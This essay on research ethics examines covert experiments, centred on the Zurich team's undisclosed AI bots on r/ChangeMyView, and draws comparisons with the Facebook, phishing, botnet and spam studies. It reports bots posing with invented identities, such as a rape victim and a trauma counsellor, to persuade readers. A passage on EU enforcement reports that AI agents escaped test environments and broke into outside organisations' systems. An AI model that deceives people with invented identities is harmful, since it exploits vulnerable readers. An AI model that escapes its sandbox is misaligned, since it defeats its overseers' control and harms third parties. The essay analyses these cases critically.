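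On this view, covert bots are more like bullying than like traffic. r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI and its moderators remove what they find, so the community doesn't regard bots as a risk worth accepting. Members might still accept some risk of meeting a liar in exchange for an open forum where nobody has to give a real name, so the benchmark shouldn't be a world without any online deception.

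### The Facebook experiment

Researchers had defended a much larger experiment by pointing to what its subjects already experienced. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds, the stream of friends' posts on the site's main page. The software left out some posts with positive words for one group and some with negative words for another. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words in their own posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. After a public outcry, the journal added an expression of concern about consent.

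Facebook's defenders replied that its software already selected the posts in every user's feed. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that an ethics board could reasonably have called the study minimal risk, because gloomy posts and filtered feeds were ordinary. Many critics answered that the company's everyday manipulation of feeds was part of the problem.

Meyer's conclusion about risk seems right, but it doesn't help the Zurich team much. Facebook's experimental filter replaced its usual one for a week, and the posts came from users' real friends. The conclusion also doesn't depend on the relative reading, because a slightly gloomier selection of news from friends is well within an average person's daily life, whether or not Facebook usually filters it. The Zurich bots, by contrast, were an addition to the forum, and they resembled its ordinary life in a respect that its members had forbidden.

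A common practice can also have unusually large effects. The Hastings Center's *Was This Job Market Study Ethical?*, by Douglas MacKay and Katherine Saylor, discusses an experiment on Twitter in which well-known economists promoted the papers of randomly chosen job-seekers. Economists often promote job-seekers' papers, which suggests that the risk was minimal. But the promoted candidates received 0.4 more job offers on average, and because the number of jobs is limited, other candidates may have lost those offers. MacKay and Saylor therefore thought that the study might pose more than minimal risk to the candidates who weren't promoted.

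### The A/B illusion

Meyer had a broader explanation for the anger at Facebook. Companies and governments often impose an untested practice on everyone without much complaint, but people object to an experiment that gives practice A to some people and practice B to others to find out which is better. Meyer called this the A/B illusion, because people treat the usual practice as safe when nobody knows whether it is.

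Meyer, Heck and colleagues tested the idea in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director would print it on doctors' badges, others that the director would display it on posters, and others that the director would randomly assign patients to one of the two methods and compare the results. Participants rated the experiment as less appropriate than either method.

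Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn proposed a simpler explanation in *Critical Condition*, that people dislike an experiment about as much as they dislike the worst thing in it. Suppose half of the participants rate badges at 5 and posters at 3, and the other half do the reverse. Each method averages 4. But if everyone judges the experiment by the method they like less, it averages 3, even if nobody objects to experiments as such. In 2020, Heck, Meyer and two colleagues tested this explanation by asking the same people to rate both methods and the experiment. Many still rated the experiment below the method they liked less, so at least some of the aversion to experiments seems to be real.

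Even if the illusion is common, it can't explain the anger on r/ChangeMyView. The illusion occurs when people accept both A and B but reject a comparison of the two. All three of the Zurich team's conditions used undisclosed AI, which the forum's rules prohibited, so members had good reason to object to each one separately. The illusion would be a better explanation if members had accepted two kinds of labelled bot but objected to researchers comparing them.

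### The Zurich comments under the uniform reading

Many of the Zurich comments would pass the uniform test. One defended the seasoning on Costco's chicken, and reading it is no more dangerous than having a conversation in a supermarket queue.

The comments with invented writers are harder to defend. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the 1,532 comments claimed an identity for the writer and that 46% referred to the reader's, which could include religion, age or a history of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience and only 4% to credentials such as professional training. A language model has no personal experience, so if these labels are right, nearly two thirds of the comments relied on things that never happened. Another language model labelled the comments. The researchers checked 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic errors, but they relied on an earlier validation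 of the method for the labels on experience and credentials.

The bots also argued differently from people. They appealed to some kind of authority in almost every comment and cited outside sources in 75%. Earlier studies found that most human counter-arguments on the forum didn't appeal to authority. The bots disagreed with or corrected the reader in about 93% of their comments, although they also conceded something in 73%. People agreed and disagreed about equally often. These comparisons are rough because the human comments came from other threads. The forum's rules also require direct replies to challenge the original post, which would explain much of the bots' disagreement.

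The differences in style matter little to a risk assessment, because citing more sources doesn't make a comment dangerous. But these differences do weaken the claim that the bots only gave members more of what they already got from one another.

A board also can't clear a study by averaging its harmless comments with its worst ones. In another of HHS's examples, young athletes and people aged 65 to 80 take a strenuous exercise test. The test might be minimal risk for the athletes, but SACHRP classed the whole study as more than minimal risk because of the older group. Researchers on a public forum face the same difficulty because they can't screen who reads a comment. A story from an invented rape victim may leave most readers unharmed but seriously distress someone who has been raped.

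Samia Hurst told Horizons that the false trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, which fits this approach. Hurst also said participants should have known about the risks of humiliation and of being triggered by something the AI wrote. Hurst's stated reason, that people don't share traumatic events in everyday life, is questionable because some people do, often online. A better reason is that these people usually expect the listener to be real, and learning otherwise can hurt them in a way an ordinary bad argument does not. The university called the risks minimal, but no published evidence shows that anyone asked the people who had replied to these accounts.

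Minimal risk is a limit on the risk to each person, so a large study can stay under it and still be likely to harm someone. If each comment had a one in a thousand chance of causing somebody severe distress, the chance that at least one of the 1,532 comments did so would be 1 − 0.999^1,532, or 78%.

### Three designs

The two readings can be tried on three hypothetical tests, all on a forum where scammers already pose as counsellors.

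| Design | Relative reading | Uniform reading |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled bot argues about films and consumer products | Minimal | Minimal |
| An unlabelled bot argues about the same subjects, with no invented identity and no profiling | Minimal | Probably minimal |
| An unlabelled bot poses as a trauma counsellor and replies to people who describe abuse | Arguably minimal | More than minimal |

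The labelled bot is easy to classify as minimal risk because its readers know it is a bot and can ignore it, and disagreements about films are part of almost everyone's life.

It is less certain that the unlabelled bot on the same topics poses minimal risk. Someone may feel foolish on learning that they were talking to a bot, but most people have felt worse after a practical joke. However, the minimal-risk classification covers only risks to human subjects. MacKay and Saylor point out that US rules don't count deceived third parties as human subjects if the researchers collect no identifiable information about them. A board could therefore correctly find that this test was minimal risk without considering the moderators' workload or the loss of trust on the forum.

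The two readings give different results only for the false counsellor. On the relative reading, the scammers have made such encounters part of the members' daily life, so one more may be within the limit. On the uniform reading, the scammers don't change the limit, and a stranger who lies to abuse victims to gain their trust is well outside what an average person ordinarily meets. As with the cocaine study, better safeguards could lower the risk, but promising confidentiality wouldn't be enough, because the main danger is the counsellor. The researchers would have to remove the false identity and stay away from people describing abuse, which would leave them with something close to the second design.

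## Consent, deception and the permission of the community

Under the US rules, minimal risk is only one of five conditions for waiving consent. Even if a researcher removed every false counsellor from the design, and any ethics board would call the resulting test low-risk, that alone would not qualify it for a waiver. The last premise of the existing-misuse argument, however, would let such a test go ahead without consent if it is valuable and asking people would spoil it.

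### The other conditions for a waiver

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) allows a board to waive consent only if it finds and documents that:

1. the research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
2. the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
3. if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research with information that identifies nobody;
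4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. whenever appropriate, the researchers will give the subjects more information afterwards.

A researcher might cite the presence of other people's bots as evidence that a study's risk is low, but it isn't evidence that seeking consent would make the study impracticable or that the study needs to identify people.

Covert researchers usually argue that getting consent is impracticable. Margheim (2026) notes that for many internet projects, getting consent from enough people seems "manifestly impracticable", and nobody could collect signatures from all the members of r/ChangeMyView. But in its 2008 letter on the HHS website, SACHRP pointed out that it must be impracticable to do the research with consent, not just to obtain the consent. Convenience, cost and speed alone can't settle the matter. SACHRP also suggested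 that boards ask whether there is a good scientific and ethical reason not to study people who are able to consent.

The committee accepted the Zurich team's main defence, that asking for consent can ruin a study because people who know its purpose may behave differently. But this is a reason to withhold some details, which researchers can do after recruiting people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned participants that what they read might be inaccurate. Those who had seen possibly false claims from the chatbot received a corrective debriefing before they left. Kalla and two co-authors hid more in their experiment with the stealthy chatbot. Their participants had at least signed up to use it, but not to have it change their minds.

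### Why a likely refusal doesn't count

Expecting people to refuse is different from expecting that asking them would change how they behave, though the two are easy to confuse. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView have said that they would have refused the Zurich team. If a likely refusal made a study impracticable, researchers would need consent only from people who were sure to give it, and a community's objections would strengthen the case for not asking.

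If one poster in five agreed to take part, a study the size of the Zurich team's might take about 20 months instead of four. That is slow but possible, and speed alone cannot decide the question.

A better defence of waiving consent is that the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, perhaps by being more relaxed about AI or easier to persuade. SACHRP accepts a badly skewed sample as a reason for a waiver in its letter, so a researcher who expects many refusals can describe them as a problem of bias.

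The condition about rights and welfare rules out this move. According to the letter, a board applying this condition should consider whether the subjects in general would object if they knew about the waiver and its purpose. In one of the letter's examples, using placentas for research without asking might adversely affect the rights and welfare of people whose culture gives the placenta special significance, even if it posed no danger to their health. The CMV Mod Team described the forum as "a decidedly human space" that rejects undisclosed AI as a core value, so a board that considered whether the Zurich study's subjects would object would probably have had to refuse the waiver.

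In 2013 SACHRP proposed a shorter list of conditions for waiving consent, which left out the condition protecting subjects' rights and welfare. Under that list, a board could have approved a low-risk study that most of its subjects would have objected to, if asking them would have biased the results. The later revision of the regulations kept the condition, so the existing-misuse argument cannot justify waiving consent by showing low risk alone.

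### Wrongs without harm

The placenta example assumes that research can wrong people without harming them. Many people would say that a flatmate who reads your diary wrongs you in this way, even if you never find out and your life goes just as well, because what you wrote was yours to share or keep private.

Defenders of this view appeal to autonomy, a person's authority to make up their own mind about their own affairs. Deception interferes with autonomy because, although the deceived person still makes the judgement, the deceiver has chosen what it is based on. When an account on r/ChangeMyView describes surviving a rape, readers treat the story as evidence of a real person's experience. If a language model invented it, a reader who changes their mind has relied on evidence that doesn't exist, and has no way of discounting it.

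Even honest arguments raise a version of this problem. *Asking before arguing?*, a philosophy paper, observes that once people understand a reason, it affects their beliefs in ways they don't directly control. It therefore asks whether we should get people's consent before arguing with them. Posters on r/ChangeMyView have largely dealt with that worry by asking for arguments. But they didn't ask for arguments from undisclosed AI, and their consent to hear from other people doesn't cover it, even if the AI argues well.

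On the opposing view, deception is one harm among others, and it can be justified if it is mild, teaches us something valuable and is explained afterwards. Economists have sent employers pairs of invented job applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name sounded black or white, and found that the "white" applicants got more replies. The employers never agreed to take part, and warning them would have made the experiment useless. Each lost a few minutes, and the public learned something important about discrimination. It is hard to believe that these experiments were wrong just because they involved a lie.

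Tests of employers are an imperfect precedent for bots on a forum. An employer has power over applicants, who are entitled to fair treatment, so the employer's wish not to be tested carries less weight. A forum user who asks strangers to challenge an opinion has no such power.

One test that both sides might accept is whether the deceived person, on learning everything, would be content to have been deceived. Friends planning a surprise party may lie to the guest of honour for weeks, and nobody thinks this wrongs a guest who is delighted at the end. Some of the Zurich comments might pass this test. A member who learns that an AI defended the seasoning on Costco's chicken may well laugh, but someone who replied to the invented abuse counsellor with a true story is much less likely to. However, researchers have to predict the reaction and have an interest in predicting a mild one, and the Zurich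 team seems to have predicted it wrongly.

### Being deceived often by others

Frequent deception can make another lie less wrong. Bluffing in poker wrongs nobody, because everyone at the table has accepted it as part of the game. If all the members of a forum assumed that the life stories posted there were probably fiction, and were happy with that, inventing another would hardly count as deceiving them.

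Bluffing is ethically different in poker because the players accept it, and being common would not be enough. People on a street with many burglaries expect to lose things, but that gives the next burglar no more right to come in than the first had. Likewise, forum members who know about bots, complain about them and choose to keep a rule against them have not accepted them.

Survey evidence suggests that many social media users are in the same position. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, asked 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit which methods they thought academics had used in experiments, and 66% thought that researchers had created fake accounts. Yet when the same people rated how much different factors would affect their concern about a study, more of them gave the top rating to whether participants knew about it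 than to any other factor.

Straub and colleagues criticise two shortcuts that would let researchers ignore this wish. One is measuring a study's risk against the risk users would otherwise face, which closely resembles the existing-misuse argument. The other is treating agreement to a platform's terms of service as consent to research.

### What users say they accept

On average, survey participants found four published field experiments somewhat acceptable, so the survey does not show that users oppose field experiments in general. Participants read descriptions of the experiments, which dealt with misinformation, polarisation or hate speech, and rated each from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). Liberals' ratings were about 0.4 points higher than conservatives'.

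They then rated nine features of a study by how much each would affect their concern. These are four of the results:

| Feature of the study | Share who called it extremely important |
|---|---|
| Participants' awareness of the study | 38.3% |
| Type of data | 21.2% |
| Number of users studied | 16.1% |
| Length of data collection | 11.2% |

Most people rated even awareness below "extremely important", so the survey only weakly supports a rule that every participant must know in advance. Awareness could also include learning about a study afterwards. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, a letter about the findings, Straub goes a little beyond them by saying that nearly 40% of users "most value transparency". Participants rated each feature separately, so they could call several extremely important.

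The sample is another reason for caution, because Straub and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and its users are probably friendlier to researchers than most people. The survey also didn't ask about an AI that claims to have survived a rape. A board deciding on a particular test would learn more by describing it to people who use a similar forum and asking whether they would mind.

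### The moderators' permission

Even if everyone a bot addresses consents, the experiment can affect the rest of the community. If 500 members of a forum agree to argue with undisclosed bots, all the other members have to use a forum where any comment might come from one. The 500 cannot consent on the others' behalf to a loss of trust in the forum. In their study of the Zurich comments, Jaidka and Ahmed similarly argue that research ethics has concentrated on individual consent, while AI experiments in online communities can also affect shared norms. They suggest that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community and banning impersonation in places meant for deliberation.

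Samia Hurst told Horizons that the requirement to ask a community's authorities for permission originally applied to research in rural communities. On Reddit, the nearest equivalent is the moderators, who write and enforce a forum's rules. After the Zurich experiment, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView asked the university to require their explicit permission for any study that involves interacting with users.

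The usual excuse for secrecy doesn't apply to moderators. The Zurich team needed posters who didn't know about the bots, but it could have told a few moderators without the posters finding out. Asking the moderators for permission would have harmed the experiment scientifically only if they refused, and the likelihood of refusal doesn't justify not asking. The moderators also weren't hostile to research. They told 404 Media, in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, that they had helped more than a dozen academic teams with work that ended up in peer-reviewed journals.

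Moderators' permission would still not be enough. They are volunteers whom the members usually haven't elected, and they can't consent on behalf of someone who discusses abuse with a bot. They may also have interests of their own, and a researcher who suspects them of deleting criticism or running a forum for fraudsters can hardly give them a veto over the investigation. In such cases an independent panel of users could take their place. Straub's letter recommends citizen juries and community advisory boards, which could comment on a study's design before it starts. The case for a veto is strongest when moderators are protecting members from what the researcher wants to do to them, as they were on r/ChangeMyView.

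### Telling people afterwards

Debriefing is supposed to make up for some of what people lose when researchers don't ask for their consent first. The regulations require it only "whenever appropriate", but SACHRP specifically says in its letter that debriefing may be ethically required in studies that deceive people.

Straub and colleagues cite research in which a careful debriefing corrected false news stories that participants had read, and an estimate that fewer than 30% of papers mention any debriefing. Researchers in a laboratory can make sure that people read the correction before they go home, but this is much harder on an anonymous platform, where the researcher may have only a username and the owner may have deleted the account. People who read a bot's comment without replying leave no public trace. Those who do receive a message about an experiment from an unknown account have good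 reason to think it is a scam.

In 2020, researchers sent a debriefing message to 1,177 accounts that had taken part in an experiment on a feminist discussion forum on Reddit. Ten logged in to read the details and three withdrew their data. The rest may not have minded, but they may also have ignored the message or never seen it, so silence after a debriefing is poor evidence that people accept what the researchers did.

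The timing of disclosure also matters. The members of r/ChangeMyView learned of the Zurich experiment 40 days after the moderators, who waited for the university to answer their complaint before telling them. By then some members had gone up to five months without knowing that a story they had read was false. Persuasion can last for weeks. In a side experiment by Kalla and the same co-authors, a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved people's opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later.

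Withdrawing a person's data removes it from the study, but the person has still had the conversation. For people who confided in an invented person, the harm occurs at the debriefing, when they learn that the person wasn't real. Not telling them would spare them that harm but leave them permanently deceived. Researchers can avoid this choice only by not telling lies that would be painful to discover.

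### The AI Scientist's papers

A test of AI on people in their ordinary setting doesn't have to be secret from everyone. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that thinks up a machine learning research idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The team wanted to know whether its papers could pass peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.

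The team chose a workshop on disappointing results at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading conferences in the field. Before submitting anything, it got permission from the conference's leadership, the workshop's organisers and the ethics board of the University of British Columbia. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and could opt out. The team decided in advance to withdraw every AI-written paper after the reviews, whatever the result.

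The system produced the papers without human editing, although people chose the most promising work at each stage. Three of its papers went into a pool of 43. One scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The other two fell short. The team withdrew all three to avoid setting a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on rules for it.

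The result was modest, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, but the team needed little secrecy to get it. The team hid from the reviewers only which papers the AI had written, and it hid nothing from the organisers. It didn't have to tell anyone a false life story. The withdrawal also meant that no AI paper could take a place from a human author. The remaining burden was the time reviewers spent on three extra papers, or 7% of the pool.

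The team asked permission, so it did not need the existing-misuse argument. It could have made that argument, since researchers already use AI to write papers, often without saying so, and three more AI-written papers would hardly have been noticeable among a large conference's submissions.

The warning may have affected the reviews. Reviewers who suspect a paper is AI-written might judge it more harshly, or spend their effort guessing who wrote it. An open forum is also harder to organise than a workshop, because its readers come and go and no organiser has a list of them. But a forum could still use much of the workshop's procedure. Moderators who approved a test could announce that some comments over the next few months would come from AI, let members exclude themselves, and publish a list of the AI accounts at the end.

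### European rules on real-world testing

The EU's AI Act has rules for tests of this kind, and where they apply, they are stricter than the American ones. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a system or model goes on the market or into service, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Article 60 sets out how companies may test high-risk AI systems on the public outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and influencing how people vote. The national authority must approve the company's test plan, though in many cases 30 days of silence counts as approval. A test may last six months and be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

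The company also needs each subject's informed consent. Under Article 61, it must first explain the test's purpose, its length and any inconvenience, and tell people that they may refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason. Those who leave can have their personal data deleted. The only exception is for law enforcement, when seeking consent would prevent the test, and the test still must not harm the subjects. Low-risk tests have no general waiver, so a company could not avoid seeking consent by showing that its subjects already often encountered bots.

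A 2026 amendment widened the range of systems that companies may test. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the original rules covered only systems that count as high-risk because of their purpose. The change is meant to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products under a further group of EU safety laws, which cover products such as vehicles and aircraft, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The amending regulation was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and the change took effect on 2 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*).

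The EU AI Act's rules on real-world testing wouldn't cover many covert tests on forums. A bot that argues about consumer products isn't high-risk under the Act, so Article 60 doesn't apply. The Act also defines real-world testing partly by its aim, which is to gather data and check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A university that only wants to measure persuasion could argue that its experiment falls outside this definition, and a separate exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research. Academic experiments like the Zurich one would therefore still depend mostly on ethics boards for oversight.

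The scope of the research exemption was disputed in late 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission's AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still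 studying the companies' answers and might open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The wording of Article 2(8) can support either side. A developer can argue that the exemption applies because it was testing an unreleased model in a closed environment and never intended to test anything on outsiders. A regulator can answer that once an agent is inside another organisation's computers, the test is taking place in the real world, whatever the developer intended. If intention decides the matter, a company that openly plans to test a high-risk system on the public must ask people first, while one whose agent escapes by accident keeps the exemption, even though the people affected by the escape had no more say than they would have had in a covert experiment.

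## What security research learned from experimenting on live attacks

Computer security researchers were experimenting on people without their consent long before anyone posted AI comments to a debating forum. They have worked inside criminals' networks to learn how spammers make money, and sent out fake attacks to learn why people give away their passwords. They often defended this work by pointing out that the same people already faced real attacks, so these experiments are the closest precedents for the existing-misuse argument.

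Some of these experiments were substitutions, which altered or replaced an attack already under way. Others were additions, which created a new one. Suppose that a real attack does a person harm h, that the researchers' version does harm h′, and that the test reaches k people. If attacks don't make each other better or worse, the marginal harm is

- substitution: k × (h′ − h)
- addition: k × h′

If a real attack does 10 units of harm and the researchers' version does 1, replacing 100 real attacks with the milder version reduces total harm by 900 units. Sending the milder version to 100 people on top of the real attacks increases total harm by 100 units. A team that adds attacks can truthfully say that its version is ten times milder, but its subjects also receive the real attacks.

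### Altering spam that was already on its way

In 2008 there was no good public evidence of how often spam led to a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) reasoned in *Spamalytics* that the obvious way to find out was to advertise a shop through spam and count the customers. To avoid sending spam themselves, they infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely). Some of Storm's machines relayed the criminals' orders to the machines that sent the emails. The team ran eight of these relays and changed the web links in the orders that passed through them. Over three campaigns that spring, the altered orders covered almost 470 million emails.

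The new links led to imitations of the criminals' websites. One looked like the online pharmacy the spam normally advertised, but it showed an error message at checkout, so nobody could enter a card number. The other imitated a site that tricked people into installing Storm by telling them they needed special software to view an electronic postcard. The imitation offered a harmless program instead, which sent the researchers a short signal and closed. Of about 350 million pharmacy emails, 28 led to an attempted purchase. The program from the postcard site ran on 541 computers.

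Kanich and colleagues set a rule that users "should never be worse off" because of their experiment, and that it should strictly reduce the harm wherever users' property was at risk. They argued that the same people would have received the same spam from the same infected machines anyway. Unlike most people who make that kind of argument, they had evidence for it. When one of their relays failed, the infected machines quickly switched to others.

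The experiment did better than its rule required. The owners of the 541 computers ran a harmless program in place of one designed to take over their machines, although security software might have blocked some of those infections. Nor did the team make anyone else worse off to achieve this. It did deceive the visitors and record what they put in their shopping baskets, and it passed up an easy chance to help them. Once somebody had run the program, the measurement was complete, and the program could have displayed a warning about the next fake postcard. (A warning might also have alerted the criminals.)

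### Ten days in charge of a botnet

In January 2009, a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over the Torpig botnet, a network of computers infected with software that stole passwords and bank details and sent them to criminals every twenty minutes. *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, by Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, explains that the criminals had not registered some of the web addresses the machines would later report to, so the researchers registered them first. The researchers had prepared for three weeks of control but got ten days, because the criminals then changed the software. In that time, about 182,800 infected machines sent the researchers nearly 70 gigabytes of data, including the details of 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions.

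The team's principles were to minimise any harm to the victims and to the targets of attacks, and to collect enough information for somebody to notify the victims and help them.

To minimise harm, the researchers acknowledged each machine's report but never sent new instructions. They replied because machines that got no valid answer would have turned to addresses the criminals had already registered. Sending blank instructions might have stopped Torpig from targeting its victims' banking websites, but the researchers decided against it because they couldn't predict the effects on, for example, a hospital server. To help the victims, they stored the stolen data in encrypted form and worked with internet providers, the FBI and the US Department of Defense. This cooperation also got the addresses the criminals were then using suspended.

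For ten days, the stolen data went to researchers instead of thieves. This substitution was less complete than the one in *Spamalytics*, because the researchers' version of the attack still took people's passwords. A victim might reasonably object to strangers holding a record of everything they had typed into web forms, even if the strangers meant well. The researchers could answer that they needed the records to notify people, but their handling of oversight was harder to defend. According to *Why “No Worse Off” is Worse Off*, a 2013 presentation by Aycock and Sullins, the team got approval from its ethics board only after the work had begun and it had become clear that the machines were sending personal information.

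"Minimise harm" is a more demanding rule than "leave nobody worse off". The team could have followed the weaker rule while running Torpig exactly as the criminals did, as long as it didn't use the data. Under the stronger rule, it had to explain why it hadn't switched the attacks off, and it gave the hospital server as its reason. Aycock and Sullins quote a 2011 paper by Stone-Gross and others that adopted the weaker rule and also required the research to benefit society.

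### Phishing without consent

Phishing messages pose as a bank, an employer or a friend to get people to reveal passwords and other private information. To find out who falls for them, researchers often send fake phishing messages, which people receive in addition to the real ones. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, say this is difficult because an ethical experiment must not put participants at any risk, while an accurate one must succeed about as often as a real attack would. West, Hayati and colleagues, in *Spamming for Science*, describe an experiment in which researchers used details from social networks to write personalised emails to 600 university students, 72% of whom gave away their university passwords. The researchers' institution had approved the experiment.

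Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson defended such experiments in 2007, in passages that Aycock and Sullins quote. They argued that if researchers keep any information people reveal completely secure, the risks are lower than those of a real phishing attack, "to which online users are commonly exposed". They also thought many users were so used to phishing that a fake attack was unlikely to upset them.

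Someone who normally gets ten phishing emails a month gets eleven in the month of the experiment. Because the fake email doesn't replace a real one, comparing it with a real attack doesn't justify sending it. The experiment may still be defensible, because an email that does nothing with the password it obtains might do very little harm. If so, the experiment is acceptable because that harm, h′, is small, and it would be just as acceptable for people who had never received a phishing email.

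People's familiarity with phishing matters only if it makes another fake email easier to bear. Finn and Jakobsson claimed that it does, but their claim was about users who don't know the attack is fake. They suspected that telling people afterwards might harm them, and proposed this as part of the justification for not debriefing them. *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a blog post from the internet research group CAIDA, objected that this argument is self-defeating because it uses people's likely anger at being deceived as a reason to deceive them completely. It also makes the researchers' prediction untestable, since people who never learn about an experiment can't report that it upset them.

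CAIDA suggested that researchers measure how much asking for consent changes people's behaviour before deciding to go without consent. People who know they are in an hour-long study will probably be careful throughout, but they may not stay careful for a year. Even if warned users fall for fewer attacks, the low estimate that results could still persuade policymakers that phishing is a serious problem.

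Finn later took a more cautious view. In 2018, Finn and a co-author argued that phishing experiments can be ethical without full consent if researchers minimise the risks, protect people's privacy, let them opt out before the study begins and debrief them afterwards. They also argued that the sample should be small enough to debrief people in person. An opt-out is weaker than consent because anyone who misses the notice takes part by default. But it lets the people who would mind most stay out, and it works equally well whether real phishing is common or rare.

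Phishing experiments have become routine. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* (Karlzén) combined the findings of 48 papers and found that on average 21% of people fell for the emails. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* tested 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, who learned of the experiment only afterward. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* ran a phishing test at a Norwegian hospital after its researchers had told administrators and got clearance from the hospital and from research ethics committees.

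The hospital's agreement is a better defence of the test than the amount of phishing its staff already receive. The hospital has to deal with real attacks on its employees, so it has a reason to want the results, and it can stop the test if something goes wrong. Its permission can't replace the employees' own, and they may find it hard to refuse anything their employer has approved. Still, the Zurich team had no comparable permission from anyone responsible for r/ChangeMyView.

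### New spam on Wikipedia, blogs and forums

West and colleagues describe two experiments in which researchers posted spam links to imitation pharmacies that could not take payment. A University of Pennsylvania team posted the links on Wikipedia, and a team at Curtin University in Australia posted them on blogs and forums.

| | Wikipedia | Blogs and forums |
|---|---|---|
| Spam already there | Fairly rare | Over 75% of blog comments, by one estimate |
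| Links posted | 341 | 7,772 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 6,307 | 2,059 |
| Attempted purchases | 8 | 3 |
| Reviewers' view of the risk | More than minimal | Low |

The existing-misuse argument succeeded in the Australian review. Under the university's policy, a study was low-risk if it posed no greater risk than participants would face "in their normal daily routine". West and colleagues say that the experiment met this standard partly because advertisements and spam were already everywhere on blogs and forums. A departmental ethics coordinator let the study go ahead after one meeting. This is the relative reading of minimal risk, since it compared the study's risk with that of a daily routine that already included other people's spam.

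The same reasoning was extended to people's personal data. Visitors to the Australian team's site had to register with a name and email address before they could try to buy anything, and the researchers read these details before destroying them. The Pennsylvania board did not let its team keep such details at all. West and colleagues think the Australian reviewers reasoned that ordinary spam sites would see registration data, so researchers could see it too. If so, the reviewers were using spammers' conduct as the standard for university research.

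The figures for the Australian experiment also leave out the time people spent blocking spam. The team targeted 66,226 websites but posted only 7,772 links. Spam filters and moderators caught most of the others, so some of the 58,000 or so failures must have taken up moderators' time. An ethics board that counts only the spam that readers saw will miss this work.

The Pennsylvania team could not have relied on existing spam in the same way. An earlier study had found that spammers on Wikipedia were technically naive, comparatively infrequent and unsuccessful, and the experiment tested a new method meant to work better. The links lasted 93 seconds on average, but about 14,000 people still saw them. The ethics board spent about 14 weeks on the case and gave its approval only after the experiment, partly because of a misunderstanding with the researchers. It seems to have worried most that publishing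 the method would endanger Wikipedia.

The team did not ask Wikipedia's administrators for permission because a refusal would have left them on alert, biasing any later test run without their consent. That reason applies only if the team was willing to go ahead after being refused. The team did not ask readers either, because a consent request next to each link might itself have amounted to spam, and most readers ignored the links anyway. Afterwards the team described the weakness to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and offered to help fix it. It later built a spam detector that helped remove far more spam than the experiment had added.

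The detector is good evidence that the research was valuable, although nobody could have counted on it beforehand. Some peer reviewers praised the experiment, while one said it had "imposed a substantial cost on the Wikipedia community" without its agreement. The researchers left the results out of their published paper, partly because of these objections and partly because they doubted the statistics.

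West and colleagues thought this treatment was inconsistent. Another team had befriended 942 popular users of a social network and posted comments on their pages that made visitors' browsers download images, some larger than 50 megabytes. The team had no approval from an ethics board, and some reviewers complained, but a workshop published the paper. West and colleagues concluded that until the field has something better, reviewers should accept the decisions of ethics boards and judge only technical merit.

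They also accepted that *Spamalytics* was more ethically defensible than their own experiments, because it sent no new spam and made existing spam less dangerous. They found it hard to imagine doing the same on blogs, where individual spammers use their own software and there is no central flow of orders to intercept. Substitution requires a point where researchers can alter an attack, which many kinds of misuse lack.

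### The flawed Linux patches

The best-known addition of this kind had software developers as its subjects. Linux is a free operating system that runs much of the internet. Thousands of programmers submit changes, called patches, and experienced developers, called maintainers, decide which to accept. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip a security flaw past the maintainers by submitting, under invented names, a few patches that appeared to fix small bugs but would have introduced flaws. They said that whenever a maintainer approved one, they immediately pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct patch, so no bad code reached users. The university's ethics board decided that this was not research on human subjects.

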